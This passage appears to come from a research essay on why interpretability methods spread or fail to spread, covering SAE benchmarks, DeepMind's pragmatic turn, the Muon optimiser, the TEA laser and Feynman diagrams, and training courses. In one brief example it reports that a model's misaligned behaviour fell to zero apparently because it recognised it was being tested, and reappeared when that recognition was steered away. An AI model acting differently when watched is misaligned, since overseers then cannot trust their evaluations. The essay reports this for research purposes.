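The most reliable test in the audit was a newer probing test, which used 113 datasets instead of the original's 5. Even this test could not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, with three training runs of each, only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly greater than chance. Four of those seven measured how accurately the SAE reconstructed activations, which doesn't directly show whether it is useful. On many of the other measures, a different variant scored best in each set of training runs.

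Many new SAE designs are small changes to old ones, and their inventors use small gains on such tests to argue for switching. If which design scores best depends on the random starting point, a researcher who ignores the latest design may lose nothing.

### Google DeepMind's "pragmatic" programme

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had already given SAEs less priority, announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work and now preferred what it called pragmatic interpretability. Orgad and colleagues describe this as concentrating on specific problems and measuring progress with "proxy tasks". These are tasks that researchers can score today and that stand in for problems they expect in future systems.

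The team said it had learned this from its work on SAEs. For much of 2024 it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. It succeeded, but could not say how accurate an SAE needed to be for any purpose, and felt it had learned much more from tests on practical tasks.

The DeepMind team now advised researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting, reading a model's written reasoning and using probes, and to try complicated ones only when these fail. In one of its examples, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, apparently because the model was better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. According to the DeepMind team, SAEs did no better than this simple steering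 vector.

Readers disagreed about the announcement. One critic argued that asking in advance how research will be useful steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. He said he was mainly criticising a wider loss of ambition in AI safety research, for which he blamed the DeepMind team less than others. Another researcher replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability welcomed the change but thought the field should have seen the problem years earlier.

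David Bau of Northeastern University published a defence of curiosity in the same month. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argues that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. They don't dispute this, and say exploratory work should continue alongside work with practical goals.

The DeepMind team conceded that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, but expected too many people to choose it anyway because they enjoy it. The team recommended exploring for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task to test the findings on. It also acknowledged that Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic had been unusually successful at exploring first and using tasks mainly as a final check.

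Researchers have to decide how early a new method should be expected to beat a baseline. A rule that favours simple methods protects them from complicated ones that don't work. But it could also put them off a method like parameter decomposition, whose first version would have lost to simpler methods on any practical task. Its developers would then miss out on outside testing.

### Transformers and optimisers

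Researchers who train networks can measure success more simply, by comparing how well two networks predict text after the same amount of training. Even so, many published improvements in that field have failed when others tried them.

In a 2021 paper, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google retested many proposed changes to the Transformer. They put the changes into one codebase, trained the models on the same data, and compared them on several language tasks. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small changes or ones first developed in the same codebase, which suggests that software details had affected some of the original results.

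Most of these changes had never caught on, and the study suggests that the people who ignored them lost little. Some of the changes that did help, including a simpler way of normalising activations and a different kind of activation function, later became standard in models such as Meta's Llama, though they might have spread without the study.

By 2021, researchers had proposed more than a hundred optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. That year, Robin Schmidt, Frank Schneider and Philipp Hennig published a comparison of 15 popular ones on eight tasks, using more than 50,000 training runs. No optimiser won consistently, and trying several with their default settings worked about as well as carefully tuning one. Adam, which dated from 2014, remained competitive, so it had been reasonable for researchers to ignore newer optimisers.

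Adam's position began to weaken after a public contest in 2024. Entrants competed to train a small language model, about the size of GPT-2 small, to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight graphics processors. In October, Keller Jordan, who ran the contest, improved the record by a factor of about 1.35 with a new optimiser called Muon. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the size of each update across directions.

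Jordan later said he trusted this kind of evidence more than an ordinary paper because inventors of optimisers often compare them with a badly tuned version of Adam, which makes almost anything look good. In a contest, the baseline is the previous record, which its holder had an incentive to tune well. If the new optimiser contributed nothing to a record, someone else can remove that optimiser, keep the other improvements and take the record. Other people set several of the next dozen records, and all of them kept Muon. That reduces the worry that Jordan was judging his own invention.

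Within nine months of Muon's first record in the contest, an outside company had used it repeatedly on its own models, at great expense. In February 2025 the company, Moonshot AI of China, reported that with some changes Muon needed only about half as much computation as AdamW, the standard version of Adam, for the same result. That July it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a modified version of Muon.

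Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford then tested ten optimisers on models of four sizes, tuning each one carefully. In their 2025 paper, they reported that Muon and similar optimisers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. They also found that inventors had often exaggerated their gains by tuning AdamW too little. These results are hard to reconcile with Moonshot's claim of a twofold gain, though differences in how each group tuned AdamW may partly explain the gap. The study can't show how much Muon saved on Kimi K2, which is far larger than any model Wen tested.

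A 1.1-times gain in training efficiency can still be worth having because it cuts computation by about 9%, which would save roughly $900,000 on a $10 million training run. The company paying for the run can calculate this saving and compare it with the cost of switching, but few interpretability researchers can put a value on a circuit that is 9% more complete.

The contest worked partly because each attempt took minutes and everyone agreed on the goal. Interpretability tasks with an agreed answer could support similar contests, and MIB's leaderboards are an attempt at this. But someone who wins by finding the circuit a model uses to complete a sentence about John and Mary may not be able to find a circuit for deception.

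AxBench also shows a pattern similar to Muon's shrinking advantage. On the smaller Gemma model, Wu and colleagues' new steering method averaged 0.57 and prompting averaged 0.71, so the method looked competitive. On the larger model, the method's average fell to 0.52, while prompting's rose to 1.07.

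## Know-how, teachers and career rewards

A researcher may try a method because of a good benchmark result, but still has to get it working. That can take tacit knowledge, which practitioners have but don't fully convey in their publications. The best evidence of how much such knowledge matters comes from two studies of physics.

### A laser that nobody built from the paper alone

Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) traces how a new instrument, the TEA laser, spread from laboratory to laboratory. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Such lasers had been hard to build because electricity passing through gas at that pressure tends to arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory had one running in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to.

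Collins found the seven laboratories by asking each one who else was building TEA lasers. He then sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the Canadian work, but found no others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Success was easy to recognise because it meant having a working laser.

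Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one. Twice, people told him they had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

Scientists deliberately withheld some of the missing information because their universities saw one another as competitors. One admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. In other cases the experts didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A British laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium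 banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

Better documentation might have solved part of the problem. By the time Collins wrote, one article had given scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but had first phoned the authors to check the measurements. Collins accepted that he had picked a case that suited his argument, because the laser was too new for physicists to have learned the skills in training. His study shows that papers can be insufficient, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

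### How Feynman diagrams spread

Feynman diagrams need only pencil and paper, but the historian David Kaiser found in *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (2005) that this did not make them spread more easily.

To calculate how likely two electrons are to deflect each other, physicists add up contributions from every way the electrons can exchange photons, the particles of light. Each extra photon makes the contribution about 137 times smaller, so the first few are enough. But there are nine ways to exchange even two photons, each with its own long formula, and it is easy to miss one. Richard Feynman's diagrams, which he presented to colleagues in 1948, show each way as a drawing. Every line and junction stands for a factor in the formula, so a physicist can draw all the possibilities first and then translate them into formulas one at a time.

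Most of Feynman's audience couldn't follow him. Freeman Dyson, a younger physicist who had spent months discussing Feynman's diagrams with him, soon published step-by-step rules for using them. Dyson also taught the diagrams in person to other young researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where a construction delay had crowded them all into one office. Their postdoctoral appointments were short, and when they left for jobs elsewhere, they taught the diagrams to their own students.

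Kaiser identified 114 authors who used the diagrams in the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, from 1949 to 1954. The Princeton postdocs and the people they trained submitted more than four-fifths of the articles, and all but two of the remaining authors had dealt directly with Feynman. Acknowledgements in students' dissertations confirmed who had taught whom. Kaiser's book draws on archives, interviews and more than 500 scientific articles, according to CERN Courier's *Drawing Theories Apart* (2006).

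The publication figures don't prove that personal teaching was necessary, because Princeton probably attracted the young theorists who were most likely to use the diagrams anyway. Places without a teacher provide better evidence. Some departments that had no contact with the Princeton group still didn't use the diagrams years after detailed instructions were in print. Fritz Rohrlich, one of Dyson's first converts, told a student at the University of Pennsylvania to change topic or leave graduate school, because nobody there could teach the technique. Soviet physicists began to use the diagrams at a comparable pace only after face-to-face workshops with Americans resumed in the mid-1950s, though the Cold War had restricted other kinds of scientific exchange too.

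More than 80% of the authors were still students or postdocs when they began using the diagrams. Older physicists mostly kept their existing methods. The adoption inequality would predict this, since students have to learn some method anyway and have more years ahead to use it.

The diagrams also changed as they spread. Fewer than 20% of the articles used them for the long electron and photon calculations they had simplified so well. More than half applied them to nuclear particles, where each extra exchange multiplies a contribution by between 7 and 57, so the calculation could not be cut off after the first few exchanges. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi not to believe any such calculation that used his diagrams. Physicists kept drawing them, often to classify collisions or to guess which effects would be strongest, and students at Cornell, Columbia and Rochester came to draw them in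 their own teachers' styles. Adoption therefore went far beyond the uses Feynman had in mind, but a count of every use would show little about whether the calculations were sound.

### What an interpretability paper leaves out

Interpretability researchers have a big advantage over laser builders because they can copy code exactly. One British group built what it thought was an exact copy of a working TEA laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up without knowing why. A researcher who runs published code on the same model and data should get nearly the published result. Know-how becomes important when the researcher changes the model, the data or the question.

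One example is choosing hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training starts. For an early SAE, these included the size of the dictionary and the penalty on how strongly its items are active. A paper reports the values that worked on its own model, but they may not suit another. For example, the penalty shrinks activations by an amount that may barely affect an item with a strength of 10, but may remove that item altogether in a model whose activations are a tenth as large. A newcomer who copies the penalty without rescaling the activations could lose much of the dictionary.

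Recognising a failed SAE also takes experience. Some failures are easy to measure, such as a large share of items that never become active. Others don't show up in the scores, as Korznikov and colleagues found when their partly random SAEs did almost as well as fully trained ones. An experienced user will also read the texts that activate a random sample of items and check whether changing an item has the expected effect on the model. Writing down how many strange items are too many is harder than describing these checks.

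In activation patching, the difficult choice is often what to patch in. Suppose a researcher is studying the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the city and little else. Activations from a recipe change far more, so a large effect might only show that a component helps the model recognise that the text is about a building. If the two building names split into different numbers of tokens, the later words also won't line up, and the researcher can patch in the activation for the wrong word. The code will still run despite this mistake and may produce a convincing chart.

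Guides such as the one by Heimersheim and Nanda put some of this advice in writing, but written advice is only as good as its writers' understanding. Like the laboratory with the electrode equations, the APD team probably hadn't realised how much one of the method's settings mattered when it published the result it later judged wrong.

No one seems to have studied interpretability the way Collins studied lasers, for example by giving researchers only a paper and its code and recording where they got stuck. Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, because there is plenty of teaching material, experiments need little computing power, and results come quickly, though he admits he is very biased in the field's favour. He also tells newcomers that a good mentor will speed up their progress a lot.

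### Courses and mentors

The ARENA course ran twice in London in the first half of 2026. It was taught to 29 people in January and February, most of them chosen from about 370 applicants. For the May and June course, 571 people applied and 26 finished.

One week of the course covers transformers and interpretability. Participants use TransformerLens to reproduce well-known results, including those on induction heads and on sentences like the one about John and Mary. They also study probes and SAEs. The second course added attribution graphs, which map the steps of a computation, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

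Participants' average rating of their own confidence at identifying circuits rose from 4.2 out of 10 before the first course to 8.7 after it, and from 4.3 to 7.9 in the second. Nobody tested whether they had become better at it, and some people in the second course got only about halfway through the interpretability material. Participants estimated that learning the week's content equally well on their own would have taken 3.2 weeks for the first course and 2.4 for the second.

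Tacit knowledge may explain only part of this saving. Participants worked in pairs and could call a teaching assistant as soon as they got stuck, which is the kind of contact the laser builders needed. But one participant said the main benefit was structure and motivation, more than faster learning. A course can therefore help people adopt a method even if everything they need to know is already in print.

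MATS is a research fellowship that matches newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants for that summer's places. Interpretability has been one of its largest subjects, and MATS reported that 52% of presentations in the winter 2023–24 cohort featured it. Alumni also take projects with them, as the Princeton postdocs did. One told MATS about returning to a PhD at Imperial and trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a PhD project.

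These numbers are large for a small field. The two ARENA courses taught 55 people in half a year, while a mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, drew over 600, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. But many ARENA and MATS participants go on to work in other parts of AI safety, and some who stay in interpretability would have learned its methods anyway.

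Nanda's written guides can reach people who never get a place. In September 2025 he advised spending at most a month on the basics and then learning by doing small projects of one to five days. He says everyone should be able to code four techniques: activation patching, probing, using an SAE someone else has trained, and finding the texts that most strongly activate part of a model. He lists steering vectors as useful but optional.

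None of this shows which methods people use afterwards. ARENA surveys its participants on the last day about their skills and career plans. MATS's 2025 alumni survey covered jobs, funding and publications, and its 123 replies came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. A better test would compare the methods in alumni's later papers with those in papers by applicants who narrowly missed a place. With so many applicants, there should be enough people to compare.

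### How a few teachers can set the defaults

The people who teach interpretability methods are often the people who build the tools. At ARENA's first course of 2026, all three guest speakers on interpretability came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. They included Nanda, whose TransformerLens library the course teaches, and Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, writes some of its material, and is the first author of *Gemma Scope 2*. ARENA was planning a chapter on pragmatic interpretability within months of the DeepMind team's announcement that it now preferred that approach. Nanda apologises in his guide for linking so often to his own work, which he says he knows best.

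This arrangement makes sense because the person who built a tool usually knows the most about how it fails. Similarly, Collins found that the British laser builders got most of their information through one well-funded defence laboratory, which he thought was open with the universities because it was too far ahead to fear them as competitors. Large AI companies may be generous with their researchers' time for the same reason, and they also get to meet possible recruits.

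Teaching can give a method a lead that grows quickly. Suppose each teacher of a method trains six people a year, and two of the six become teachers the next year. A method that starts with one teacher has 3 after one year, 9 after two and 27 after three, by which time 78 people have learned it. If the author of a rival method starts teaching two years later, the rival has 3 teachers at the end of the third year and has been taught to 6 people. The first method gains this lead without anyone comparing the two, because most newcomers never met anyone who could teach them the second.

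People trained in the same method can check one another's work and help when something breaks. In the winter of 1950, a graduate student and two postdocs kept getting different answers from Feynman diagrams for what should have been the same calculation. They exchanged increasingly detailed letters to find out why, which they could do only because all three were using the same technique.

People who learn from the same exercises may also learn the same mistakes. If every newcomer learns to patch with one kind of input, few will notice what other inputs would show.

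A small group of teachers can move a whole cohort to a new method faster than scattered researchers would switch on their own, so uniform training doesn't necessarily keep old methods in use. ARENA says that techniques in AI safety can become obsolete within months, and it made its largest ever expansion of the course material between its two courses. This is good if the teachers have chosen well, but if they drop a method too early, few people will still know it well enough to argue for it.

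It is unclear how concentrated this influence is. MATS has about 100 mentors per cohort, and at ARENA's second course one of the three interpretability speakers came from the UK's AI Security Institute. American physicists depended much more heavily on Dyson. Measuring this for interpretability would require a record of who taught whom, like Kaiser's, and nobody seems to have made one.

### What authors gain from a new method

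Newcomers also need publications. At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, over 60% of scholars said their publication record was an obstacle to a career in AI alignment. This gives them a reason to choose projects that will make a good paper, which in this field has usually meant proposing a method.

The main evidence for this is the count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which 77% of 617 papers proposed one. They searched NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conference abstracts for words such as "interpretability". They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining machine-learning models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

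To check the answers, the researchers drew 25 random pairs of a paper and a question, answered the questions themselves, and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. The checks were also spread over 20 questions, an average of only one or two each, so they give very little evidence of how accurately the model recognised new methods. But the model would have to be wrong about a great many papers for new methods to be in the minority, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found broadly similar patterns at leading conferences on computer vision and NLP.

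In the same count, 11% of the papers had user studies and 17% had new ways of measuring the quality of explanations. The count doesn't show how many papers retested someone else's method. It also doesn't show that 77% is unusual, since other branches of machine learning reward new methods too.

Researchers get much more credit for introducing a method than for maintaining one. A new method has a name, and anyone who uses it, improves it or beats it has a reason to cite the original paper. Updating old code to run on new models rarely produces a paper, however many people depend on it. The maintainer of TransformerLens, for example, had to ask donors to fund his work.

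Helping people use a method can also delay an author's next project. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that invitations to conferences and lectures had halted his development work for a year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles.

Retesting a method is risky for a different reason. If the method works, reviewers may say the paper contains nothing new. If it doesn't, the original authors can reply that the testers set it up badly. This reply is hard to dismiss because it is sometimes true, since testers may lack the tacit knowledge a method requires. The British laboratory's failure to make its electrodes, for example, did not show that the laser was badly designed. A careful tester may have to spend weeks with the original authors before anyone will believe a negative result.

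Benchmarks partly avoid this problem because a benchmark is itself something new that other people can cite. AxBench and MIB, for example, retested existing methods on a large scale. A team that checks one existing method on one new model has nothing similar for others to cite.

Orgad and colleagues see the same imbalance between new methods and practical applications. They argue that reviewers accept papers for the novelty of a method without asking what anyone can do with it, while work that puts a method to practical use may be dismissed as "merely engineering". Authors therefore have little to gain from the extra work of applying their methods. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of machine learning has this problem too.

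At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, at least one reviewer called the work insufficiently actionable in 21.8% of submissions. This has been cited as evidence that authors neglect applications. The share is notable for a workshop on that subject, but it doesn't show that applied papers are harder to publish. Testing that would require comparing acceptance rates for applied and methods papers of similar quality.

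Researchers who make a method usable are sometimes well rewarded. Dyson's two articles on Feynman diagrams received more citations than Feynman's own, even years later. But besides explaining the diagrams, Dyson derived them from first principles and showed that the approach worked for calculations of any complexity, so physicists had new results to cite as well as instructions. Julian Schwinger, who had developed a rival approach, still dismissed the diagrams as "pedagogy, not physics".

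### The case for many new methods

A young field may need a high share of new methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues want less work on new methods, but they also present the arguments for it. New methods can help practitioners now, while better foundations may take years. Deep learning also advanced through trial and error, and much of the theory came later or is still missing. Interpretability might develop in the same way.

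They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because researchers could see whether a network made better predictions. Explanation methods have no such measure, so more of them may only add to the confusion. They aren't asking anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt research on networks' internals that aims mainly at scientific understanding, which could include much of mechanistic interpretability.

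Both sides have a point, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each new method has a 2% chance of being widely useful. The chance that at least one is useful is then 18% if researchers publish 10 methods and 87% if they publish 100. Trying many methods helps when good ones are rare and nobody can tell in advance which they will be.

Someone still has to find the 2 or so useful methods among the 100. Suppose the authors' own tests pass every useful method, and also pass 10% of the others by mistake. About 12 methods then pass, including the 2 useful ones. If an independent team retests those 12 with the same error rate, about 3 remain, including the 2 useful ones. A researcher picking at random from the methods that passed would have a 1 in 6 chance of choosing a useful one before the retest and a 2 in 3 chance after it. The more new methods a field produces, the more retesting it needs,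 but retesting brings authors little credit.
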